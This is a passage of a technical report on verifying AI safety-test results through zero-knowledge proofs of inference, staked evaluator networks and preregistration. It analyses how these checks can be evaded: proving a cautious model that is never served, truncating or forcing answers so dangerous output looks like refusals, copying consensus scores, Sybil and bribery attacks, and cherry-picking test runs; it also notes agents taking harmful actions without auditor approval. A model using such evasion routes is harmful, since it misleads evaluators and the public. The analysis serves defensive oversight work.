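| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as an image generator four times its size. Checking a proof is easy in every case, but producing one is much harder for the developer. South and colleagues found that the memory needed for the proving key was the main limit on model size.

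A language model needs one of these proofs for every token. Proving the 50,000 tokens of the running example would take about 4.4 years on one machine, even for nanoGPT, a toy model with one 32,000th of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B.

### From years to hours

Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of realistic size (7 billion parameters). At that rate, one prover would need 132 million seconds, or 4.2 years, for the running example.

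Most of that time is avoidable. Once the model has written an answer in the ordinary way, one proof can cover all of its tokens in a single pass, as a re-run can. The running example then needs 500 proofs instead of 50,000. Each proof takes longer, but proving time grows much more slowly than the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

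Provers are also faster. Solberg reports that the system described in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. An earlier GPU system, zkLLM, was the first to handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it at 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The table applies these and later speeds to the running example. The figures for the last four systems are for one GPU.

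| System | Model | Measured speed | Time for 500 answers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by Karvonen and colleagues (2025) | 7 billion parameters | 2,646 s per token | 4.2 years | Not stated |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 s per pass | 2.2 days | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 s per 512 tokens | 18 hours | Yes, in the full protocol |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | At most 13 hours | No |
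| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 tokens per second | 77 minutes or 5.3 days | Yes |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. zkLLMPoT's 131 seconds is an estimate. Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation on artificial data and added up the results, without running a whole model. The total excludes the commitment to the weights, which takes roughly half an hour for a model of this size but is needed only once.

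zkLLMPoT proves a score on texts that the auditor supplies. For a safety test, the auditor could write a refusal to each dangerous request and ask what probability the model assigns to that refusal. This is informative, but a model that assigns a refusal high probability can still comply some of the time. To prove the 450 refusals, the system would also have to show that the model generated each word of the answers.

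Sable does prove this, and its proof covers every token, the stopping rule and any random choices. The table is based on one 4,096-token proof per answer, which is wasteful for answers of 100 tokens. If the software could pack many answers into one proof, and the prompts were also about 100 tokens long, the whole test might take about 40 minutes. Even with 500 separate proofs, the test would cost only about $32 at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents each. Those proofs would fill about 66 gigabytes, and a verifier with one CPU core would need 2.6 hours to check them.

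However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so Sable is meant for open-weight models. A developer with closed weights could stay below that number in one test, but not if it also had to answer users' challenges indefinitely. For an open model, a verifier with a suitable GPU could repeat the calculation in about 2 seconds per 4,096 tokens, so the proof mainly helps people without one.

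FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026, comes closest to the models that matter most for safety. Llama 4 Maverick has 401 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes text in windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. Checking all 50,000 output tokens this way would take 5.3 days. An optional mode checks every token of an answer at once, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top-ranked choice. If this mode runs at the same speed, the test would take 77 minutes.

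Proofs still add far more computing time than enclaves, which now slow a model by a few percent. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to read the same text. This overhead is manageable for a test of 500 short answers, but it would be too great for every request a company serves, or for agents that write millions of tokens per task.

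### What the proof leaves open

Companies normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, but these proofs cover a copy that uses whole numbers, which makes it a slightly different model. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 and the 16-bit original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points below the originals. Solberg didn't measure refusals, so the effect on a safety score is unknown.

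A developer could remove this difference by also serving the whole-number copy to users. Sable's copy generated text about as fast as a standard 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of its speed when handling 32 at once. If the developer serves the original instead, it may be unable to prove answers that users challenge, even if it is honest, because the two versions sometimes choose different tokens. Song's system is designed to avoid this problem by checking the ordinary floating-point calculation directly, within a permitted rounding error.

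Even a perfect proof of the test covers only the committed weights, so a developer could commit to a cautious model, prove its score and never release it. Song describes a related attack, Hollow-LLM, in which a model has the architecture of a large one but contains so many zeros or simple patterns that it needs little computation. The hollow model's proofs are valid because its answers come from the committed weights. Later challenges would expose either trick if the developer served a different model.

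Randomness is another gap. As in a re-run, the developer must not choose the seed. Sable derives the seed from a number the client supplies. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, so an evaluator would have to run the test at temperature zero. FlashProve also accepts an answer the developer has cut short. Some answers begin with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions, and a developer could make these look like refusals by keeping only the first sentence.

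The proof also doesn't cover anything beyond the model's own calculations, such as grading. If a second language model grades the answers, its grading needs proofs too, which would roughly double the work if the two models are the same size. South and colleagues point out that a programming test would require a proof that the code the model wrote ran correctly. Grading by a human expert can't be proved this way, because nobody can write a circuit for human judgment.

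Like a re-run, a proof doesn't show that the results a model received from its tools were genuine, and Song lists this among the things FlashProve-Next doesn't cover. Someone other than the developer would have to sign those results, or the tools would have to run inside an enclave.

### Mathematics in place of a vendor's key

A proof depends on correct software and on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, whereas an attestation depends on a manufacturer's keys and on nobody having opened the machine. Solberg puts the soundness error of Sable's interactive protocol, a mathematical bound on how often a false claim gets through, at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹. Owning the building, the chips and the cables doesn't help a developer prove a false claim, which makes proofs attractive to states that don't trust each other's hardware.

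EZKL's keys rely on public parameters, and creating them also produces secret numbers, known as toxic waste. Anyone who kept all of these numbers could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute to the parameters in turn, and the parameters are secure if at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret. Hash-based systems, such as Sable and FlashProve, don't need this procedure.

Software is the weaker point, since a circuit with one missing constraint can accept a false result. Solberg tested this on a small model. One forgery used the wrap-around to change every token the model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one constraint had been looser. Such an error is as serious as a stolen attestation key, because the forged proof passes every check and leaves no trace.

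Anyone can look for such errors if the circuit is public, and fixing one protects every later proof. FlashProve's developers have verified their protocol's soundness with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they have only tested the C++ and GPU code that implements it. A proof system is less trustworthy when outsiders can't examine it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August 2026, the start-up Attestable hadn't said which proof system it used, and nobody outside the company could repeat its published benchmarks.

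### Proving only part of the test

A developer can commit to all 500 answers and then prove only a random sample that the verifier chooses. As in a re-run, a sample of 29 gives about a 95% chance of catching a developer that forged 50 answers. Proving 29 answers would take about an hour instead of 18 at zkLLMPoT's speed for 13 billion parameters, and 89 days instead of 4.2 years at the 2025 system's speed. The verifier doesn't need the weights, which it would need to re-run the sample.

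Other designs prove a random part of the calculation behind each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to all the numbers inside the model, then reveals the numbers on a randomly chosen path. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof discloses the weights on that path. A design by Lim and Yong, which Song summarises, divides a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 blocks and proves five of them in about 21 minutes. Only three of the five are chosen at random, so the random selection would have roughly a 2% chance of including a single false block. The selection also has to come from a source the developer doesn't control. Otherwise, the developer could generate a new selection every 12.5 milliseconds until one missed the false block.

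Sampling within an answer works well against a host that wants to save money, because running a cheaper model makes most of the calculation false. It works badly for a safety test. With its default settings, FlashProve-Next may accept an answer in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song can lower this to 10% by checking 2,073 samples instead of 315, which takes about 6.6 times as much work. But a developer that forges a 100-token refusal by forcing only its first word, as in the earlier example, changes only 1% of the tokens. A safety evaluator should therefore sample whole answers and have the developer prove each in full.

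Proving the scoring step takes less computation than proving the answers. The developer or evaluator publishes a hash of all 500 answers, then proves that the file with this hash scores 450 under the published grading rule, so nobody else has to read the dangerous answers. The proof has to repeat the hashing, but the main part of that takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block in Solberg's system, or about 9 milliseconds for a 200-kilobyte file. A simple grading rule, such as a search for certain phrases, would also add little computation.

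Such a proof doesn't show where the answers came from, but an enclave could sign the same hash when the model produces them. In Google DeepMind's pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers outside the enclave. If the staff had signed their marks, a short proof could have shown that a published total matched the marks without revealing any individual mark.

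## Open networks that pay evaluators for agreement

An open network uses financial incentives to encourage honest evaluation, whereas re-runs, attestations and proofs give a verifier evidence about a computation. Anyone who puts down a deposit can join, run tests and earn rewards, usually in a cryptocurrency. The members don't have to know or trust one another, but the network has to make honest work more profitable than making up a score.

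### When honest work pays

Running a test costs money, so an evaluator who expects nobody to check will earn more by skipping it and submitting a plausible score.

Suppose an evaluation costs the evaluator c, and the network pays a reward R for it. The evaluator has also deposited a stake, S. The network audits a share q of the reports, and an audit exposes an invented report with probability d. An evaluator who is caught loses both the reward and the stake. The average profits are

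honest report: R − c

invented report: R − q·d·(R + S)

so honesty pays if

q·d·(R + S) > c.

If the network audits 5% of reports and an audit catches 90% of invented ones, the chance of catching an invented report (q·d) is 4.5%. For a test that costs $50, the reward plus the stake (R + S) then has to exceed $1,111. With a $60 reward, the evaluator has to stake more than about $1,051, which is over 17 times the reward. Auditing 10% of reports would cut the minimum stake to about $496.

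Each job needs its own stake. If an evaluator could take 20 jobs at once on a single stake of $1,051, inventing all 20 reports would save $1,000. Audits would have a 60% chance of catching at least one invented report, so the expected loss would be only about $690, including the forfeited rewards.

False alarms limit the scheme in a different way. An honest evaluator who makes $10 per test and wrongly loses $1,051 has lost the profit from more than 100 tests. If audits wrongly condemn a share f of honest reports, honesty pays only if

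q·(d − f)·(R + S) > c,

and honest evaluators make a profit only if q·f·(R + S) is less than R − c. Both conditions can hold only if f is less than d·(R − c)/R, which is 15% in this example. With a higher rate of false alarms, no combination of stake and audit probability works, because any stake large enough to deter idle evaluators also ruins honest ones.

All of this assumes that an audit can tell a real report from an invented one. The network can re-run part of the test if it has the model's weights. It can also slip in questions with known answers. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the organisation behind the Bittensor network, which pays for AI work, suggests inserting such questions with probability p and setting penalties in proportion to 1/p. This is essentially the honesty condition solved for the stake. The paper leaves the idea for future research.

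Many networks can't audit this way, or the people who run them don't want to pay for it. These networks instead compare the evaluators' reports with one another and pay the evaluators who agree.

### How CoEvalChain shares out its rewards

These payments rely on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate can still coordinate if one answer stands out. Each person picks the answer they expect the others to pick, which is now called a Schelling point. Designers of evaluation networks hope the true result will be that answer, because everyone who runs the test will find it.

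Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this to benchmark scores in *InfiCoEvalChain*. Their system, CoEvalChain, runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together.

1. Evaluators deposit tokens to join. The system chooses among them by reputation, gives lower priority to those who have already done many tasks, and looks for a mix of skills, employers and education.
2. It divides the test into overlapping parts of similar difficulty, so that several evaluators can receive the same question.
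3. Each evaluator runs the model and publishes a hash of the score combined with a random number.
4. After the deadline, the evaluators reveal their scores and random numbers, and the system checks them against the hashes.
5. The system finds the median score, M, and shares out 100 tokens according to how close each evaluator came to it.

Publishing the hash first is meant to prevent copying, but the published formula still allows it. A copier could submit someone else's hash, wait for that evaluator to reveal the score and random number, and then reveal the same ones. BRAIN, a design described in *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023), prevents this by including the sender's address in the hash, so nobody else can use it.

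In CoEvalChain's reward formula, s_i is an evaluator's score and w_i is the resulting weight:

w_i = exp(−(s_i − M)² / (2σ²)), and the reward is 100 × w_i / Σ_j w_j.

The width σ is k times the median distance of the scores from M, where k is between 1 and 1.5.

Suppose five evaluators measure what percentage of a set of dangerous biology tasks a model can complete. They report 71.0, 71.4, 71.8, 72.0 and 78.0. The median is 71.8 and the median distance from it is 0.4, so with k = 1.5, σ is 0.6.

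| Reported score | Distance from the median | Weight | Reward (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.0 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 13 |
| 71.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 25 |
| 71.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 72.0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 30 |
| 78.0 | 6.2 | 0.00 | 0 |

Suppose the evaluator who reported 71.8 never ran the test and copied the number from the developer's announcement, while the one who reported 78.0 spent a week finding prompts that drew out more of the model's capabilities. The network pays the first evaluator the most and the second nothing, even though the second found a real hazard, and the consensus score does not reflect that hazard.

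The developer's own figure is a Schelling point, because every evaluator knows it and knows that the others do too. Hiding the reports until the deadline doesn't stop evaluators from converging on that figure when they can all look it up beforehand. A network built to check developers could end up repeating their claims and giving them more authority, because a hundred evaluators have signed them.

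Yang and colleagues calculated that about 3% of their evaluators would have earned close to nothing. They present this as successfully identifying and punishing outliers. But the experiment they describe used their own test runs and no dishonest evaluators, so those 3% had presumably run the test properly and got an unusual result. They also don't specify when an evaluator loses its stake, so the published rules don't show whether an evaluator could profit from idleness.

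### Whether CoEvalChain's scores are more reliable

CoEvalChain's main claimed advantage is stable scores. Yang and colleagues ran each model ten times on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and found an average standard deviation of 1.67 points between runs. Scores for the ten best models on the public leaderboard varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.91. They report that decentralised evaluation reduced the variation between runs to 0.28.

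The comparison is uneven because each centralised score comes from one run, while each decentralised score is the average of ten results. Averaging ten independent results cuts the standard deviation by more than two-thirds, so one laboratory could get most of the improvement by running the test ten times.

The detailed results also don't match the headline. For the five models with full figures, the standard deviation on HumanEval averaged 0.51 under decentralised evaluation, with a range of 0.30 to 0.95, and 1.92 under centralised evaluation. Averaging scores alone would have reduced the centralised figure to 0.61, so decentralisation itself would explain little of the difference.

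Yang and colleagues also give a formula for how many participants a network needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the acceptable error and 1 − δ is the level of confidence. For an error of 4 percentage points and 80% confidence, they get 28. The formula actually gives 720, and 28 is roughly what comes out if one forgets to square ε. The mistake matters less than it seems, because the formula counts single yes-or-no results. Two evaluators who each ran 500 prompts would supply 1,000 of them. Random error is therefore a weak reason to recruit a large network.

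A more serious problem is that the ten configurations used different temperatures, cut-offs for unlikely tokens and repetition penalties, so each was a different procedure P in the evaluation claim. Their average score can be very stable and still not measure what the original test measured. Qwen-3-14B averaged 54.7 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench under centralised evaluation and 43.5 under decentralised evaluation, a gap many times larger than the variation between runs. An 11-point change in a safety score could decide whether a developer releases a model. If the aim is to learn how a model behaves under different settings, the network should report a score for each setting instead of one average.

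### Copying on Bittensor

Bittensor, where participants have real money at stake, consists of many subnets, each of which pays for a particular service, such as model outputs, computing or storage. Participants called miners provide the service, and validators score them. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes an earlier version of the rules, under which 41% of a subnet's new tokens went to miners, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner. A validator's share depended on its stake and on how closely its scores matched the consensus, which gave more weight to validators with larger stakes.

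Some validators stopped testing the miners and copied other validators' scores, which were public. Opentensor acknowledged in 2024 that copiers earned as much as honest validators or more. It also showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting the exact consensus. Honest validators disagree slightly with one another, so each usually differs somewhat from the consensus. A copier can match it exactly by calculating the stake-weighted median of their scores. Backers then move their stakes to the copier because it pays better returns, which gives it more influence over the consensus.

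Bittensor uses a form of commit-and-reveal to deter validators from copying each other's scores. Validators encrypt their scores with a time lock that opens automatically after a set period, so copiers can see only old scores. According to Bittensor, automatic opening also stops validators from choosing which scores to reveal.

This works only if old scores are wrong. Suppose that the correct score changes with probability p between rounds and that reporting an outdated score costs a copier L. Copying saves c, the cost of the test, so it stops being profitable when

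p·L > c.

In Opentensor's proof, the correct scores change half the time, so honest work pays if it costs less than L/2. But in a safety test of a fixed model, the model's weights don't change, so p is close to zero and last month's score is still a good answer. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* concedes that if scores are too static, "nothing can prevent weight copying". It recommends designing subnets in which miners have to keep improving. That makes sense for a market in computing services but doesn't help measure a model that stays the same. For scores that change about once a week, the paper suggests another mechanism, Liquid Alpha 2, which can remove copiers from a subnet.

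An evaluation network could reduce copying by having everyone test a new model in the same round, before there are any earlier scores. Using new prompts in each round would help less, since the model's overall score would probably be similar to its earlier ones. A better defence is to make each evaluator commit to all 500 answers, so that a copier has to invent 50,000 tokens that will pass an audit. That makes d high again, but only if someone can carry out the audit.

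### TRUST's blind protocol

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network whose members judge the quality of a model's reasoning. It includes a protocol for a public leaderboard that hides the questions from developers and the developers' names from the graders.

1. The test's sponsor encrypts the questions, publishes their hash and deposits a stake.
2. The developer publishes the hash of an exact version of the model and deposits a stake. If the developer withdraws the model later, the network invalidates its score.
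3. Several independent machines run the model on each question and record the answers.
4. Graders mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the network publishes the score permanently.

This would make it hard to switch models after the test or remove a bad result. Blind grading also protects against favouritism, but text classifiers can often recognise unrelated models by their style, so a determined grader could probably identify the model. The bigger restriction is that the independent machines need the weights, so the protocol suits only open-weight models unless every machine has an enclave that both sides trust.

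TRUST uses checking programs, language models and human experts to grade work. A piece of work needs at least two thirds of the votes, weighted by stake, to pass. Huang and colleagues assume that the programs never make mistakes, the language models err 5% of the time, honest experts err 30% of the time, and one expert in ten is dishonest and always votes wrongly. They calculate that sound work will pass 84.7% of the time when there are five experts and four must agree.

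Their own formula gives 39%. Each expert votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability that at least four of five do so is

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

A committee like this would reject most of the good work it saw. It would need better experts, a lower threshold or both.

The payments have a different weakness. Graders earn 6 tokens when they agree with the consensus and lose 8 tokens in up to half of the cases when they don't. Huang and colleagues prove that honest graders will profit and malicious ones will lose money, but their malicious graders always vote wrongly. An idle grader would do something more sensible, such as always voting "pass". If the consensus is right and a share h of the work deserves to fail, the idle grader earns on average

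6(1 − h) − 4h = 6 − 10h.

If 10% of the work is bad, always voting "pass" earns 5 tokens per vote, while an honest expert who errs 30% of the time earns 3 and has to do the reading. Always voting "pass" is wrong only when the work is bad, so honest grading pays better only if the share of bad work exceeds the honest error rate by enough to cover the cost of grading. TRUST includes honeypots, which are test items with known answers. They would solve the problem if enough of them were items that should fail, but with a 30% honest error rate, such items would have to make up more than 30% of everything the graders saw.

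### Robust averages and peer checks

Proof of Quality is a way to check, with less computation, the output of a network in which strangers run language models. Other participants use small models to score each answer from 0 to 10, and the network combines the scores to decide how much to pay the scorers and the host that produced the answer. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some scorers are unreliable or dishonest in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. The researchers all work for DGrid AI, and they tested only a simulated network.

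The experiment used 2,000 answers from five models, each marked by five scorers. The stand-in for true quality was the number of words an answer shared with a reference answer. One scorer's marks had a correlation of −0.49 with this measure, so it tended to give higher marks to worse answers. Taking the median of the five marks instead of the mean raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.75. The scorers had seen the reference answers, which makes the task easier than judging an open-ended safety test.

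The median works well when a minority of scorers are malicious but fails when a majority are. The table shows how attacks changed the hosts' average payment when four of the five scorers were malicious and the network drew three scorers per answer.

| Attack | Change with the mean | Change with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to marks | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% |
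| Lowering every mark | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Raising every mark | +39.3% | +44.9% |

At least two of any three scorers were malicious, so the attackers always controlled the median. When they all pushed in the same direction, an honest scorer's score had no effect on the median but still affected the mean.

Tian and colleagues also gave each scorer a trust rating that rose or fell depending on how far its scores were from the consensus. This performed barely better than the simple mean. A scorer gained trust whenever it was within 5 points of the consensus on the 10-point scale, and most were much closer, so ratings tended to rise to the maximum. A stricter rule would still measure trustworthiness by agreement, so a well-coordinated group of attackers would look very reliable.

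Gaia, a network of privately run nodes that serve open-weight models, checks which model a node is running by comparing its answers with those of other nodes. Yuan and colleagues prefer this staked network to enclaves. In their design, validators repeatedly send questions to all the nodes that should be running the same model, which can number over 1,000. Another model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Every 12 hours, the network flags nodes whose answers are far from the rest, and these nodes can lose rewards, be suspended or forfeit their stake.

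In a trial with 20 factual questions, each asked 25 times, Yuan and colleagues found that the average answers of different models were 32 to 65 times as far apart as one model's answers were from one another. This ratio is too high because their distance formula sums over all 1,536 dimensions, while their scatter formula averages over them. If both are summed, Llama's scatter is about 0.24, and the models' average answers are 0.16 to 0.31 apart. Two averages of 25 answers from the same Llama node would typically differ by about 0.07, so the method can still tell these models apart, but not from a single answer.

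The trial compared models of different families or sizes but included no quantised copies, which other outside tests struggle to detect. The method also assumes that most nodes are honest. If 600 of 1,000 nodes switched to the same cheaper model, the validators would flag the 400 honest ones.

None of these papers reports a network in use for safety evaluation. Gaia and Bittensor have real participants, but Gaia's validators check a model's identity, not how dangerous it is. Bittensor lets subnet owners define what they pay for, so someone could set up a safety subnet, though it would have the same copying problem. CoEvalChain had not been released as of February 2026. TRUST comes closest to a safety result. In benchmark tasks, agents that needed its auditors' approval for sensitive actions took harmful actions 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.2% without that requirement. But this tested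 a safeguard and doesn't show that strangers can measure a model's risks.

### Paying for informative answers

An evaluator can agree with others by working hard or by giving the most common answer. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules from economics, is meant to reward only agreement that comes from work. Tian and colleagues describe it as rewarding reports that help predict other people's reports. Opentensor recommends peer prediction for tasks where nobody will learn the true answer.

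One version compares two graders on many items and pays them for how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their grades would match on different items. Suppose two graders sort the 500 answers into refusals and dangerous answers. Refusals make up 90% of the answers, and each grader is right 95% of the time, independently of the other.

- Two honest graders agree on the same answer 90.5% of the time. Grades for two different answers match 75.9% of the time, simply because most are refusals. The difference is 14.6 points.
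- A grader who marks everything as a refusal matches an honest one 86% of the time on the same answer and 86% on different answers. The difference is zero.

If the payment is one dollar times the difference, the honest grader earns 14.6 cents per answer and the idle one earns nothing, even though always giving the most likely answer produces a lot of agreement. The rule requires many separate grades, so the network would have to collect a grade for each of the 500 answers instead of one total.

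Graders can still profit from a shared shortcut. Suppose 90% of the answers begin with an apology, and both graders mark exactly those as refusals without reading further. They agree on every answer, and their grades for different answers match 82% of the time, so they earn 18 cents per answer, more than they would by reading carefully. Some answers apologise first and then give the dangerous instructions, and these graders would wrongly mark them all as refusals.

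Under Bayesian truth serum, another payment rule, people give their own answer and predict what others will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. This could help the evaluator who reported 78.0 if several others had found the same hazard and the rest had expected nobody to find it. But the rule usually needs a large group, and it rewards a surprising report even if nobody has checked that it is true.

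A claim that a model has a dangerous capability can often be checked. An evaluator who finds a prompt that elicits the capability can share it for others to try. The network could pay a bounty if they reproduce the result, no matter how many evaluators missed it. This would suit safety testing better than paying for agreement, because one confirmed success outweighs any number of failed attempts. Evaluators who found nothing would still need to be paid for honest work, and the network would need audits to check that they did it.

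### Collusion and fake identities

Commit-and-reveal hides reports from the public record, but evaluators can still tell each other their scores in private. One person can also pretend to be many evaluators, called a Sybil attack. Networks require stakes partly to make such attacks expensive.

Requiring a deposit may not make fake evaluators expensive enough to create. Suppose 50 honest evaluators have each deposited $1,051, and a developer secretly creates 51 more. The developer has to deposit $53,601, which is very little for a large AI company. It then controls the median and can report whatever score it likes. The network penalises only those who disagree with the majority, so the developer gets its deposits back and earns most of the rewards. It loses only the use of the money for a few days. Weighting votes by stake stops people from gaining votes by splitting their money between accounts,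 but the developer can buy the same majority with one large deposit.

CoEvalChain's formula is unusually vulnerable to this. If more than half of the evaluators report exactly the same score, the median distance from the median is zero, so σ is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the software handled this by paying only exact matches, three colluding accounts out of five would take the whole reward. CoEvalChain also gives frequent participants lower priority, which could encourage them to come back under new names, depending on how much reputation a new account starts with.

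Choosing a random committee for each test helps when attackers are a minority. If they hold 30% of the accounts in a large pool, they get a majority on 22% of three-person committees and 10% of nine-person ones. But if a developer holds that 30% and can order the same test ten times, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one nine-person committee that its accounts control.

Bribery can work without fake accounts. A developer could promise everyone who reports 90% that, if 90% is not the consensus, it will make up their lost reward and add a little extra. Each evaluator is then better off reporting 90%, whatever the others do. If they all do so, 90% becomes the consensus, the network pays them, and the developer owes nothing.

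A network can keep fake accounts out by checking who people are. In Gaia's design, an organisation of its members has to approve each validator. That makes Sybil attacks much harder but lets the organisation choose the evaluators, which open networks were supposed to avoid. The alternative is an audit whose result doesn't depend on the majority. If the software's results are exactly reproducible, as in Gensyn's Verde, a single honest evaluator can prove the rest wrong. This again requires access to the weights, so open networks are much better suited to checking open-weight models than closed ones.

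### Dangerous prompts and findings

Open networks make it harder to keep dangerous prompts secret. At the 2% yearly risk per evaluator assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak rises from 18% with ten evaluators to 87% with 100. Anonymous strangers are probably more likely to leak than government institutes, and the network can punish them only by taking their stake. Losing a $1,051 stake won't stop someone who can sell the prompts to a developer for more. Wording each evaluator's copy slightly differently could at least show whose copy leaked.

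If the model complied with a harmful request, its answers are more dangerous than the questions. A blockchain is designed so that nobody can delete anything from it, which is useful for scores but dangerous for a working pathogen recipe. Huang and colleagues would put only hashes and verdicts on the public record. They would store the full text elsewhere in encrypted pieces and give each grader the keys to only a few. This protects a company's trade secrets, since one piece reveals little about the whole. It protects less well against misuse, because a single piece may contain the step an attacker was missing.

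Time-locked encryption has a similar drawback. On Bittensor, the lock opens automatically so that validators can't hold back an inconvenient score. If the locked file contained dangerous instructions, nobody could stop their release, even if the developer needed another month to fix the problem. Even a score alone can help an attacker by showing which model is most capable of causing harm. After such a finding, a developer can restrict access to a closed model but can't recall open weights.

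An evaluator who finds a hazard could publish only a hash of the evidence, to prove they had it by that date, and send the evidence to a few vetted organisations. If those organisations reproduced the result, the network would pay the bounty, and the organisations would decide with the developer what to publish and when. The network would depend on these trusted institutions to handle its most important findings, while evaluators in the open network would search for hazards and run routine tests.

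## Recording every run and linking it to the model in use

A re-run, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a model really refused 450 of the 500 prompts. None of them shows how many times the developer ran the test before it got that score. If N equally good runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best one lies above the true value by an average of

c_N × σ,

where c_N is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. At the 1.67-point spread that Yang and colleagues measured between runs of a programming test, the best of ten is about 2.6 points too high. The first few extra runs bring most of the gain, so a developer doesn't need to discard many results to benefit.

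### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Providers could publish one variant's score and keep the rest private. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena.

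*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of the role of luck in which two identical copies of a Cohere model were submitted to LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from the error.

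The two sides also disagree about how much a provider can raise its score by testing several variants and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and gave two figures that are hard to reconcile. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objects that they chose the simulation's variance arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points per score. The two Cohere scores had a standard error of about 11 points, if the published margins are 95% intervals. With errors of that size, the best score among 27 identical models would be more than 20 points too high on average.

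LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so luck in the early votes affects the score less over time. If a provider tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. But a safety score from a fixed set of prompts gets no new data after publication, so any boost from luck is never corrected.

LMArena also says that private testing helps developers find their best model, and part of the gain is real. Suppose the true refusal rates of ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score has a chance error of 1.3 points. The top score will be about 3.7 points above the average of the ten, and 2.6 of those points will reflect a safer model. The developer could remove the other 1.1 or so points, which are due to luck, by choosing a version on one set of prompts and then testing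 it once on another. Outsiders would need evidence that the developer ran the second test only once.

### Fixing the plan before the first run

That evidence has to start before the test does, with preregistration. The table shows a possible plan for the 500-prompt test.

| What the plan fixes | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights and settings | Testing several versions and naming the best |
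| Test | Hash of the 500 prompts | Swapping in easier prompts |
| Number of runs | Three, with the average as the result | Reporting only the best run |
| Scoring rule | Hash of the grading program; an empty answer is a failure | Changing the grading after reading the answers |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the third run; repeat a run only if the server crashes | Continuing until the score is high enough |
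| Interpretation | The developer delays release if the score is below 85% | Moving the threshold afterwards |

The stopping rule affects how likely a developer is to get an inflated score. A model with a true refusal rate of 90% has about an 8% chance of scoring 92% or more in one run. If the developer can run the test up to ten times and stop once the model scores that high, the chance rises to more than half.

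Companies rarely have to commit in advance to how they will interpret their test results, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks them to. A company gets full credit only if its report states whether it registered beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change its conclusion.

A plan that only the evaluator holds is weaker evidence than one deposited with a third party. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when models can stop reasoning early, reports that its plan was hashed in the study's own repository but not deposited with a third party. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not when that was. A dishonest evaluator could also hash ten different plans in private and later reveal only the one that worked.

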